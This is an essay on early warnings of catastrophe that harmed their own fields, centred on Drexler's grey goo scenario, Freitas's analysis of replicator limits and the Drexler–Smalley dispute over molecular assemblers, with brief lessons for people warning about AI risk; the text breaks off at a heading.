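# Grey goo and other early warnings of catastrophe that damaged their own fields

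## How an early warning can damage a field

An early warning of catastrophe is a public claim, made while the evidence is still thin, that some technology or state of the world could do harm on a very large scale. Some such warnings have led to timely action. Others drew ridicule, and in a few cases the ridicule had effects that lasted after the argument ended. Researchers avoided the subject, officials wrote rules for the wrong danger, or the public took the next warning less seriously. The best-known cases date from the 1980s onward and include grey goo, the idea that self-replicating nanomachines could escape control and consume the biosphere; nuclear winter, the claim that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet after a nuclear war; the year 2000 problem, a fault in how computers stored dates; and several outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering (reflecting a little sunlight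 away from Earth to cool it) that researchers or their sponsors called off. Each case raises the question of whether the warning, or the way people dismissed it, caused the damage, and how.

### Terms

A tail risk is an outcome that people judge unlikely but that would be catastrophic, such as a reactor accident that spreads radiation over a region. Even when someone who warns of a tail risk is right about the danger, the catastrophe usually doesn't happen.

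Stigma is a loss of standing that makes researchers, funders or officials avoid a subject whatever its merits. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Steven Teles's history of the American conservative legal movement. Teles writes that conservative legal ideas carried a stigma in law schools, and that the Federalist Society, which students founded in the early 1980s, helped reduce it.

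Boundary work is how established scientists mark a claim or group as outside legitimate science. The sociologist Gieryn developed the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). One of his examples is the anatomists of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, who kept phrenologists (people who read character from the bumps on a skull) out of the city's lecture halls and learned societies.

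The false-alarm effect is the tendency of people to respond less to warnings after earlier ones did not come true. A family that has taken shelter three times from tornadoes that never touched down may stay upstairs for the fourth. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues reviewed the research in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). About three in four American tornado warnings had been false alarms in the previous five years, but the researchers found mixed evidence that people respond less as a result.

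The prevention paradox, in the sense used here, is that successful prevention leaves no visible disaster and so makes the warning look false. The columnist Munshi (2020) reported in *The ‘prevention paradox’* that people had begun to call the COVID-19 lockdowns a gross over-reaction, and that infections had risen again where governments gave in and eased them. Epidemiologists also use the phrase in an older sense, for measures that do a population much good but offer each person in it very little.

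### Four kinds of damage

Scientists in neighbouring fields can damage a subject by shutting it out. Muehlhauser saw this pattern in two small fields, cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (the proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines). Advocates in both fields sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they wrote dismissively about established science in neighbouring fields. Scientists in those fields resented the publicity, which some wrongly believed had brought in a lot of money, and they united against the advocates. According to one cryonicist, whose account Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the threat of a lawsuit stopped them, amended their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott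 the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

The public and officials can give later warnings less weight when the disaster predicted by an earlier one did not happen. The earlier warning may have been false, or it may have been true and people prevented the disaster by heeding it. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened. Experts who had nothing to do with the first warning can also lose credibility, since the public may not distinguish much between one group of experts and another.

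Misfit occurs when officials write rules for an imagined danger and miss the real one. The US Food and Drug Administration was long reluctant to allow food irradiation because of worries that it might harm consumers. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), count this among the few genuine regulatory false alarms they could find. While the agency hesitated, germs that irradiation could have reduced stayed in the food.

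Diversion means that people spend money and attention on a dramatic danger and have less for likelier ones. This can happen even when a policy on an unlikely but severe risk is defensible at the time. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 virus, and one of them died. Health officials had reason for alarm because no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic after it, and according to one theory, virulent strains returned every sixty or seventy years. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until the signal was clearer, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccine for the whole population. Some 40 million people out of 200 million received it, and the epidemic never came. According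 to Hansen and Tickner, the program led to some unintended deaths and took resources from other serious health risks.

### Rival explanations

When a field loses its standing after issuing a warning, sympathisers tend to blame stigma. Three other explanations should be considered in every case: the claim may have been wrong, its advocates' manner may have offended people, or the people who dismissed it may have had funding and reputations to protect.

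In the phrenology dispute, all three apply. The bumps on a skull do not reveal character, so the anatomists were right on the main point. The phrenologists' leader, George Combe, also held that popular opinion could certify scientific truth, which was unlikely to persuade specialists, and he wanted to join science to Christianity at a time when a religious backlash could have hurt other scientists. And the anatomists had posts and reputations that a successful science of phrenology would have threatened. Gieryn reports that Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, while physiological psychologists later adopted selected ideas from phrenology. This is weak evidence that Combe was not rejected only because his doctrine was false, since in that case the ideas would probably have been rejected too.

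Gieryn writes that scientists are likely to turn to boundary work when they want to extend their authority into someone else's territory, keep rivals from sharing that authority, or protect their independence by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. The last motive matters most for warnings of catastrophe. If the public comes to fear a technology, scientists who work on something with a similar name have a strong reason to say that the feared technology is someone else's fantasy. But Gieryn does not accuse scientists of bad faith. He says that treating their arguments as mere cover for professional interests would mean assuming a gullible public and a cynical profession. Companies are sometimes cruder in protecting their interests. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents in which companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if someone linked their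 products to a hazard.

On the question of manner, Muehlhauser's own survey contains a counterexample to his account of cryonics. Scholars in law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, built their field by telling scholars in neighbouring fields that they were wrong. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled colleagues such as Richard Posner spending six weeks on family law and then writing articles on why everything that everyone in it said was "100 percent wrong". The field still flourished, and by 1990 two-fifths of federal judges had attended one of its training seminars. Its members published in the law reviews, where the scholars they criticised also published, and foundations paid for centres at the leading schools. Rudeness seems to do a field much less harm when its members have publishable work to support their criticism.

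Some evidence can roughly separate these explanations, though most real cases will fit all three to some degree. If the claim was wrong, critics with nothing at stake should reject it too, and their technical reasons should hold up years later. If the problem was how the warning was delivered, a quieter advocate of the same idea should get a better reception. If people dismissed the warning to protect their interests, the loudest critics should be those who stood to lose money or positions, and their opposition should soften when the threat to them passes.

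### Why slow growth proves little

A field can stall for reasons other than stigma, as nuclear power in the United States suggests. Orders for American reactors slumped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, though critics of precaution date the long halt in reactor building from the accident and blame fear. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 plants then planned or under construction by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine, and between 1975 and 1978 they ordered only 11 new units. Hansen and Tickner attribute most of this to inflation, the cost of borrowing and weak demand for electricity, and part of it to public opposition. The accident may well have deepened the slump.

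A field can also stay small for reasons other than bad publicity. Its experiments may be too hard for the available tools. Ned Seeman worked on DNA structures for about twenty years before the methods were good enough to attract many other groups. The field's goal may also be infeasible, which Muehlhauser says could fully explain the slow growth of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. He is "very uncertain" that publicity and hostility made much difference to either. Evidence that they did would include a funder or department on record as avoiding the subject because of its reputation, a decline that began only after the field was dismissed, and ideally a similar field that was not dismissed and grew.

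### Which warnings people remember

Anyone who draws lessons from past warnings works from a biased sample. Few people write histories of warnings that worked, because there is little to tell when nothing unusual happens. Warnings that backfired come to mind first because they left behind a dispute to write about. As a result, early warnings may look riskier for the people who issue them than they are.

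The best attempt to count false alarms supports this. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and assembled 88 cases that somebody had called an over-reaction. They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not there. As Hansen and Tickner report in a later chapter, four cases met this standard. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the cases came from a handful of authors.

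Four in 88 does not measure how often warnings do harm. The open cases could still prove to be false alarms, and the definition leaves out every alarm on which regulators took no action. After a 1998 paper suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, vaccination rates in Britain fell, and large studies then found no link. The episode does not count as a false positive because health agencies never restricted the vaccine, although parents had acted on the warning. Exclusion and stigma can also do harm without any action by regulators.

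Collections of cases can also be biased toward warnings that were right. Hansen and Tickner's chapter appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The series covers dangers such as radiation (first credible warning in 1896), asbestos (1898) and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer (1974). The agency acknowledges that most of its cases are warnings that were right and that governments ignored. A reader who knew only those volumes would conclude that people should always warn of dangers early.

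The anthropologist Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, found the same difficulty in forecasts of how the public would react to nanotechnology. Forecasters had almost no public reaction to study yet, so they first had to choose an older technology for comparison, and that choice determined much of the forecast. General laws did not help because they came in opposing pairs. For example, many cases show journalists greeting a new technology with enthusiasm, but many also show them turning on one that disappoints. Toumey concluded that anyone's selection of past cases is "somewhat arbitrary and unavoidably selective", and he advised people to admit this beforehand and name the feature they base the comparison on.

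Toumey then tried it himself, choosing hype as the feature, and found two very different precedents. Cold fusion, the 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion in a simple electrolytic cell, came with promises of nearly free energy. Its collapse ruined a few careers, but nobody had been afraid of it. Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, came with promises just as large, but a small group of experts controlled a powerful technique that outsiders could not understand or inspect. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings on Harvard's plans for a laboratory, and the city council then temporarily banned the research. A forecaster who looked only at hype could have predicted either outcome. Toumey traced the difference to unequal power and to scientists who seemed careless of public safety.

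The choice of precedent affects budgets. The planners of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, funded research on social and ethical questions from the start. Schummer (2004), in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, suggests that they had learned from the consumer revolt against genetically modified organisms and from the debates over the Human Genome Project. If they had taken cold fusion as their precedent, they would have had little reason to fund this research.

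Grey goo, nuclear winter, the year 2000 problem and the cancelled geoengineering experiments all involved a claim of large-scale danger that reached the public before experts had agreed on it. They differ in most other respects, which limits how far lessons from them apply to a new field.

### Early entry into AI policy

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on risks from advanced AI as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, when the field was very young. He surveyed them to learn how to help such a field grow. Early entry means starting advocacy or rule-making on a risk before its science and institutions are settled. It is attractive in a young field because each newcomer can hope to make more of a difference when few people work on the problem.

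Bioethics is the most encouraging case for this hope. In the 1960s American doctors' organisations showed little interest in the ethical questions raised by heart transplants and research scandals, and theologians and philosophers took them up. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984 about 84 per cent did, and the newcomers had written the textbook. Muehlhauser guesses that $10–20 million from foundations and other funders played a major part. The bioethicists also shaped early laws and court decisions that still carry unusual weight. They tended to be more cautious about new medical techniques than doctors were, and generations of medical students learned to reason in their terms. People still disagree about whether that was good.

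The founders of cryonics were also the first to work in their area, and they set the reputation that later entrants have to work with. According to the same cryonicist, professional societies passed over cryobiologists with ties to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign.

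## Grey goo: the scenario, its spread and Drexler's retraction

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people would learn to build things atom by atom. He wrote that toolmakers had always handled trillions of atoms at once, whether they were making flint axes or silicon chips, but living cells already worked more precisely. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, follows instructions on a strand of RNA much as old factory machines followed punched tape. Drexler took this as proof that molecular machines could be programmed. He thought biochemists might one day design proteins to serve as motors and bearings, then assemble them into tiny robot arms that could handle single molecules.

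Most of the book is about what such arms could make. In the foreword, Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, listed stronger and lighter materials, better spacecraft, and devices that travel through capillaries to repair cells and perhaps reverse ageing. Grey goo takes up a few short paragraphs in the eleventh of fifteen chapters. Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He reported that people who followed nanotechnology called this the "gray goo problem". He explained that the machines need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than crabgrass.

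### The arithmetic of doubling

Both the promise and the threat came from the molecular assembler, a proposed nanoscale device that would build structures by positioning reactive molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors would bring molecules to the arm, and a tape would direct its movements. Drexler supposed that an assembler could place a million atoms a second, because a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second.

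To copy itself, the device would also need spare arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. The computer alone would take about 100 million atoms. Drexler put the total at less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the device would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

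The first machine and all its copies keep making copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings and produces 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, machines. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time. At a billion atoms each, the 69 billion machines would together weigh less than two milligrams. Another 29 or 30 doublings, which take about eight hours, would bring the total to a ton. Drexler wrote that the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days, but that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before.

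This passage comes from the fourth chapter, on abundance, where Drexler explains that goods would be cheap because a factory that can build more factories out of ordinary chemicals costs little more than the chemicals. He could hardly promise such wealth without raising the question of what would happen if the copying did not stop.

### What would limit the growth

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, made what he described as the first quantitative attempt to find out which shortage would end the replicators' exponential growth. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) began with the fastest case. He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited supplies, and with machines already spread evenly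 over the planet, its descendants could convert the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Self-replicating machines would find most of their carbon and energy in living things. Designs of the time used a great deal of carbon, which makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust. Rocks also hold too little usable energy for machines to spread down through the ground by consuming them, while the living matter on a square metre of land stores at least ten times the energy that sunlight brings there in an eight-hour day. Shortages of other elements could limit the speed of copying. Sulphur is so scarce in both organisms and rocks that waiting for it might slow each copying cycle by a factor of up to 41 in those designs.

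A swarm of machines released at a single point and carried by the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to reach the whole planet. An attacker could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced points.

The tightest limit Freitas found was waste heat. Machines that break and remake chemical bonds give off energy, and the Earth can lose heat to space only as fast as its surface temperature allows. He wrote the shortest possible time for the last doubling, when half the biosphere is already gone, as

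t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the heat released in that doubling, R the Earth's radius, ε the emissivity of the surface (how readily it radiates), σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T the surface temperature in kelvins and S the heat that already arrives from the sun. A faster swarm makes t smaller, so T has to rise. Freitas assumed that the machines would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built, which was typical of designs that did not try to save energy. A swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would then take some 20 months to finish. If the last doubling took about twelve days, the surface would reach the boiling point of water, and at three or four days it would reach the temperature at which wood ignites. On these assumptions Drexler's phrase about days was wrong, because machines that worked so fast would burn their own food.

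Freitas concluded that people who watched for the heat would have time to respond. He also thought such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident, since an omnivorous replicator would take a long and deliberate engineering effort. His reassurance has weak points, mostly visible in his own figures. If the machines wasted a thousand times less energy, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything, though he knew of no design that could do this. He also considered airborne machines that build themselves from atmospheric gases and run on sunlight. These would be very hard to make, but they could darken the sky within two days of release. Existing instruments would detect them at a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, only about three and a half hours before complete cover, though better dust monitors might give earlier warning. As a remedy, Freitas proposed a planet-wide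 net carried by some 4 × 10²² defensive nanorobots, so the defenders would need to have mastered the technology already.

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, and a long research programme on defences. Readers who followed the subject welcomed his numbers. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for bringing them to a debate that had relied on generalities, but complained that his paper's title was needlessly opaque, with two coined words that nobody would know. Freitas's more exact name for grey goo, "ecophagy", meaning the eating of an environment, never caught on.

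### How the phrase spread

*Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction, brought Drexler's nanotechnology to a mass readership with a feature in November 1986. In the 1990s, it was mainly enthusiasts who discussed safeguards. Members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to inform the public about the technology, debated regulation throughout the decade. According to Freitas and Merkle, workshop participants developed these ideas further, and the institute turned them into formal guidelines in 1999 and 2000.

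The phrase reached a much wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* put an essay by Bill Joy on its cover. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a designer of the Unix operating system, so it was hard to call him an enemy of technology. He wrote about genetic engineering and robotics as well as nanotechnology, and proposed giving up some lines of research altogether. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. Journalists, however, tended to remember the grey goo. Phillips (2003), in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, summed up the essay for British academics as a tale of nanobots that replicate out of control and advance on humanity in a grey tide.

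Even a careful reader like Freitas confused Joy's words with Drexler's. When he quotes the warning from *Engines of Creation*, he ends with a sentence that calls grey goo "a depressing ending to our human adventure on Earth" and says that it could stem from a simple laboratory accident. That sentence comes from Joy's essay, which Freitas cites as one of his reasons for doing his analysis, and does not appear in Drexler's chapter. Drexler had already written that the world could not afford certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers, but Joy made the worry more vivid and more casual.

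Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, published the novel *Prey* in November 2002. In it, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve, infect people and cause them to melt, according to University of Toronto Magazine. Within a year, a footnote in the law article *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* listed the novel among signs of the growing debate, alongside denunciations by anti-technology activists, and cited a sceptical review by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

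Scientists who worked on nanomaterials were exasperated. Vicki Colvin, who directed a centre for biological and environmental nanotechnology at Rice University in Texas, told Phillips that no laboratory had demonstrated a self-replicating machine and that many of her colleagues were not working on anything like it. She partly blamed futurists who promised a cure for everything, saying they invited equally wild predictions of doom. Peter Singer, a bioethicist at the University of Toronto, warned that scientists who thought the stories too silly to answer would suffer for their silence.

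In Britain the phrase became associated with Prince Charles after newspapers reported in late April 2003 that he feared a grey goo catastrophe. He wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* of 11 July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny self-replicating robots would one day devour the planet, an idea he thought belonged in science fiction. He worried about more ordinary harm, and quoted a retired Cambridge engineering professor who would not have been surprised if nanotechnology brought upsets like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. The ETC Group, the Canadian campaigners who called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research in January 2003, had also set grey goo aside to focus on the risks of toxic particles and engineered organisms.

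### Safe exponential manufacturing

A month before the prince's article, Drexler had himself tried to withdraw the scenario. With Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he published "Safe exponential manufacturing" on 9 June 2004 in *Nanotechnology*, a journal of the Institute of Physics. They used the term "exponential manufacturing" for production systems that can rapidly and cheaply increase their own capacity. They argued that engineers could achieve this growth without building anything that could grow out of control.

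The early proposals had made molecular manufacturing and self-replication look inseparable. According to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release for the paper, Drexler focused on self-replication at first because his 1981 article took biology as its model. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a non-biological approach. He and his colleagues later worked on the idea of a desktop factory, in which fixed machines join nanoscale blocks into progressively larger parts until the product is complete.

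Phoenix and Drexler called a system of this kind "autoproductive". It can make another system like itself, but only when people supply materials, power and instructions. A self-replicator in the dangerous sense does all this by itself, as a bacterium does. According to the Institute of Physics release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a runaway machine would have to be tiny, self-contained and mobile, carry complete directions for building a copy, hold all the equipment for turning living matter into raw material, and lack any built-in limit.

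A desktop factory has almost none of this. It does not move on its own, runs on purified feedstock and cannot break down plant matter. A robot arm removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket. The factory also does not undergo small mutations, so it could not evolve new abilities as Crichton's swarms do. Engineers could develop it without passing through a dangerous stage, because the early machines would be tools that could not operate by themselves.

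Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's proposed desktop system, with a mass of about a kilogram, could still copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, had described a factory that should also be able to duplicate itself. If it doubled every hour and had enough feedstock, one such machine could become nearly 17 million in a day. Unlike with grey goo, people can stop this growth by cutting off the supplies. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, some engineers had already preferred the term "exponential assembly" to "self-replication" because readers are less likely to confuse it with living things.

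Growth on this scale also led Phoenix and Drexler to rank deliberate weapons above accidents as a danger. Phoenix said a large and convenient manufacturing capacity could produce powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantity and lead to an arms race or a war. Governments would pay for such weapons, which would be easier to build than runaway replicators. A runaway replicator would take great effort and bring its makers little reward. Phoenix and Drexler therefore asked policymakers to think first about military competition and arms control. They still considered replicators a danger, and wrote that governments can and should prohibit building anything that resembles a dangerous one.

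Their argument works well for accidents but less well for deliberate release. A government that wants to win a war has little use for a machine that destroys everyone's crops, but a small group bent on destruction might release one anyway. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* objects that safeguards against accidental replicators do not remove the threat of deliberate ones, and that the world would need a kind of technological immune system before such machines became possible. Freitas had devoted a section to malicious release for the same reason. Phoenix and Drexler's case for treating weapons as the first concern therefore depends on a judgement about likelihood, which nobody could test because neither the factories nor the replicators existed.

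Drexler had already published this ranking in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), his second popular book, written with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. One chapter, which the Foresight Institute has put online as *Limits and Downsides*, describes accidents as apparently manageable and abuse as "the far greater problem". Drexler's correction had been in print for nine years when Joy's essay appeared, but it had not displaced the earlier picture.

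### Drexler's regret

Nine days after the paper, Drexler (2004) explained himself in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, published in *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, a British weekly for academics. He writes that in 1986 nanotechnology seemed to offer a cure for cancer and an end to dependence on fossil fuels, and he feared the public might be so taken with these benefits that it would ignore the drawbacks. He sketched a worst case so that people would weigh the risks as well. He expected some discomfort, but not that swarms of nanobugs would dominate the popular idea of the technology.

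When asked what he would do differently if he could go back twenty years, Drexler said he would have picked a less "appealingly alliterative" term than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which would have attracted less attention. He would also have started sooner to describe molecular manufacturing as the work of desktop-scale factories rather than a process inspired by biology. Readers might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. But he would still have raised the danger, because he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without addressing the risks.

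"Retraction" is a somewhat loose word for what Drexler did. He withdrew the emphasis on the scenario and called it an obsolete distraction, but in the same article he wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. In the Institute of Physics release he said that nobody could build such a machine with the tools of the day. Newspapers had trouble with his two-part position. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that its use for weapons was a far more serious danger.

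The name probably mattered less than Drexler thought, and less than the picture it described. Freitas offered a forbidding alternative in the same month as Joy's essay, and people still said grey goo, though by then that phrase had a fourteen-year start. The passage in *Engines of Creation* is frightening without the nickname, and a novelist could have taken his swarms from its omnivorous "bacteria" alone. Drexler could not easily have offered the image of a printer in 1986, since by his own institute's account the non-biological design came only with *Nanosystems*.

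He also had reasons to prefer this explanation. He led an institute that promoted molecular manufacturing, which the chemist Richard Smalley said could not work, and it would have been easier for him to admit to choosing a bad name than to concede Smalley's point. Drexler believed that the fear had done its damage through other scientists. "Nanotechnology" had come to cover many almost unrelated fields, and he wrote that people in those fields had been so eager to escape any link with grey goo that they had falsely denied his original ideas.

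Drexler's experience suggests that people who warn about AI should illustrate the danger they think most likely, because readers will remember the picture long after they have forgotten the qualifications. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, the paperclip maximiser, an AI turns the whole world into paperclips because someone gave it the goal of making them. The example quickly shows how a capable system could do harm without malice. But readers can reply that nobody would build anything so foolish, and the example leaves out people who would deliberately use AI as a weapon, much as grey goo left out the arms race that Drexler came to fear more. A duller name might help a little, though it would not stop novelists. Drexler's delay in correcting his picture seems to have harmed him more than the name did. By 1992 his designs no longer needed free-floating replicators, but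 his best-publicised correction came in 2004, after *Wired* and *Prey*. Someone who changes their mind about how an AI system is likely to do harm should correct the old picture at once, in places where the people who saw it will see the correction.

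## The Drexler–Smalley dispute and the exclusion of molecular manufacturing

Drexler believed that fear of grey goo had led other scientists to deny his ideas. The most prominent of them was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had got him started in nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of a national research programme in the field. But he did not believe that anyone could build a molecular assembler, and he thought that talk of its dangers threatened public support for the rest of nanotechnology. In 2003 the two men debated in open letters whether assemblers were possible, while Congress was deciding whether to order a study of the question.

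### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley put his case to general readers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. He wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. He pictured an assembler as a machine that picks up atoms one at a time and sets them down in a chosen pattern. He argued that every atom near the site of a chemical reaction pulls on its neighbours, so a machine in full control would have to hold all of them at once. This would take many fingers, which are also made of atoms, and too few would fit in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom would bond to the finger that carried it and the machine often could not let go.

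Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal that year. In 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. He wrote that no published design had such fingers, and he called Smalley's machine a straw man. Since 1981 he had proposed holding reactive molecules, which are much easier to grip than single atoms, and bringing them together at a chosen spot. Enzymes and ribosomes already steer reactions without fingers.

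Drexler was right about his technical papers, but his popular book, *Engines of Creation*, had encouraged the picture that Smalley attacked. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes from the book, Drexler promised machines that would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", a few at a time. He also based his replication arithmetic on the number of atoms an assembler could place each second. A chemist who came to the idea through the book, as Smalley did, could easily imagine a robot that handled single atoms.

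*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the open letter on 1 December 2003 with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced them as a debate over whether such devices were physically possible. In a friendly first reply, Smalley apologised for any offence and took Drexler to agree that the fingers would never work. He then argued that molecules would be harder to control than atoms, because each contains several atoms that might move out of place, and that the machine would therefore need even more fingers. He was assuming that something outside a molecule has to hold each of its atoms, which Drexler denied.

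### Enzymes and water

Drexler had mentioned enzymes as an example of chemistry without fingers. Smalley read him as proposing an assembler with enzyme-like tools and based a dilemma on that reading.

Smalley argued that if the assembler's tools were enzymes, it would need water, nutrients and perhaps a living cell inside it to produce the enzymes. It would also have to pick out the right enzyme, hold it at the right angle, notice when it broke and replace it. Even then, it could build only things that are stable in water. Living organisms make wood and bone, but they cannot make steel, copper, titanium or silicon crystals, so such an assembler could never produce a laser or a memory chip. If the tools instead worked without water, Drexler was relying on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe it.

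The first half of the dilemma was weaker than Smalley made it look. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a review that Congress ordered, pointed to enzymes that work at high temperatures and pressures. It added that the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis works in a very strong electric field, not in ordinary watery surroundings. Engineers had also begun to replace biological parts of such molecules with artificial ones. Smalley's main complaint, however, was about materials, and none of these molecules made steel or silicon.

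### Machine-phase chemistry

Drexler accepted the other half of the dilemma. He answered that his desktop factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots, and would rely on computers, conveyors and positioning devices. He called the chemistry "machine-phase", in contrast to chemistry in solution.

Molecules in a solution collide at random, so a chemist who wants one of many possible products depends on some groups of atoms being more reactive than others. In Drexler's scheme, a machine would bring two chosen molecules together at a chosen place and keep everything else away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could act as a solvent or a catalyst. The machine could also hold the molecules in the best alignment while they collided more than a trillion times a second. Drexler applied transition-state theory,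 which chemists use to estimate reaction rates, and concluded that a device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches, provided that its designers chose suitable reactants.

The magazine printed one of his proposed reactions, which would deposit carbon on a surface. The machine would push a highly reactive carbon molecule into a strained double bond on the surface, and the two would join. It would then twist the molecule a quarter turn to break the weaker part of a double bond, and pull to break the rest, leaving the carbon behind. The force and the twist would replace the heat or catalyst a chemist would normally use.

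Smalley was not persuaded, and he made his best argument in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The right reaction requires the atoms to move along a particular path, which chemists call the reaction coordinate, through a space with many dimensions. Twenty atoms have sixty coordinates, three for each atom, and an arm that moves and turns a rigid tool sets only six. The result depends on whether the other fifty-four settle where the designer wants them. Drexler thought they usually would if the designer chose well, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and cannot move far. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he thought the designer should change the conditions or choose something else to make. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that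 more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He said real control would take a large, flexible group of atoms around the site, something like an enzyme, and that would bring back the need for a liquid.

### Gaps in both arguments

By the end, Drexler and Smalley disagreed less than their tone suggested. Both accepted that pushing molecules together can cause a reaction and that many such reactions would go wrong. They disagreed about how many would work, and how reliably. Chemists could have begun to measure this, but neither man proposed an experiment that would have changed his mind.

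Drexler never supplied the list. His estimate of speed and reliability applied to "suitably chosen reactants", but he did not say how many he knew of or what a factory could make with them. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* and to computer modelling by Ralph Merkle and others. He also wrote that the analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, which counts for less if few chemists had tried to refute it. His route from the chemistry of 2003 to a factory was only an outline, in which simple machines built in solution would help to make better ones.

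Smalley did not address any calculation in *Nanosystems* or say how short a list of reactions would be too short. Diamond repeats the same arrangement of carbon atoms, so a factory that made only diamond might manage with a handful of reactions, though it could not make the range of products that Drexler had promised. Smalley then moved from not having seen a convincing argument to claiming that nobody could build an assembler, and he treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea was impossible. Drexler had already quoted against him Smalley's own remark that scientists who say something is impossible are "probably wrong".

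### "Scared our children"

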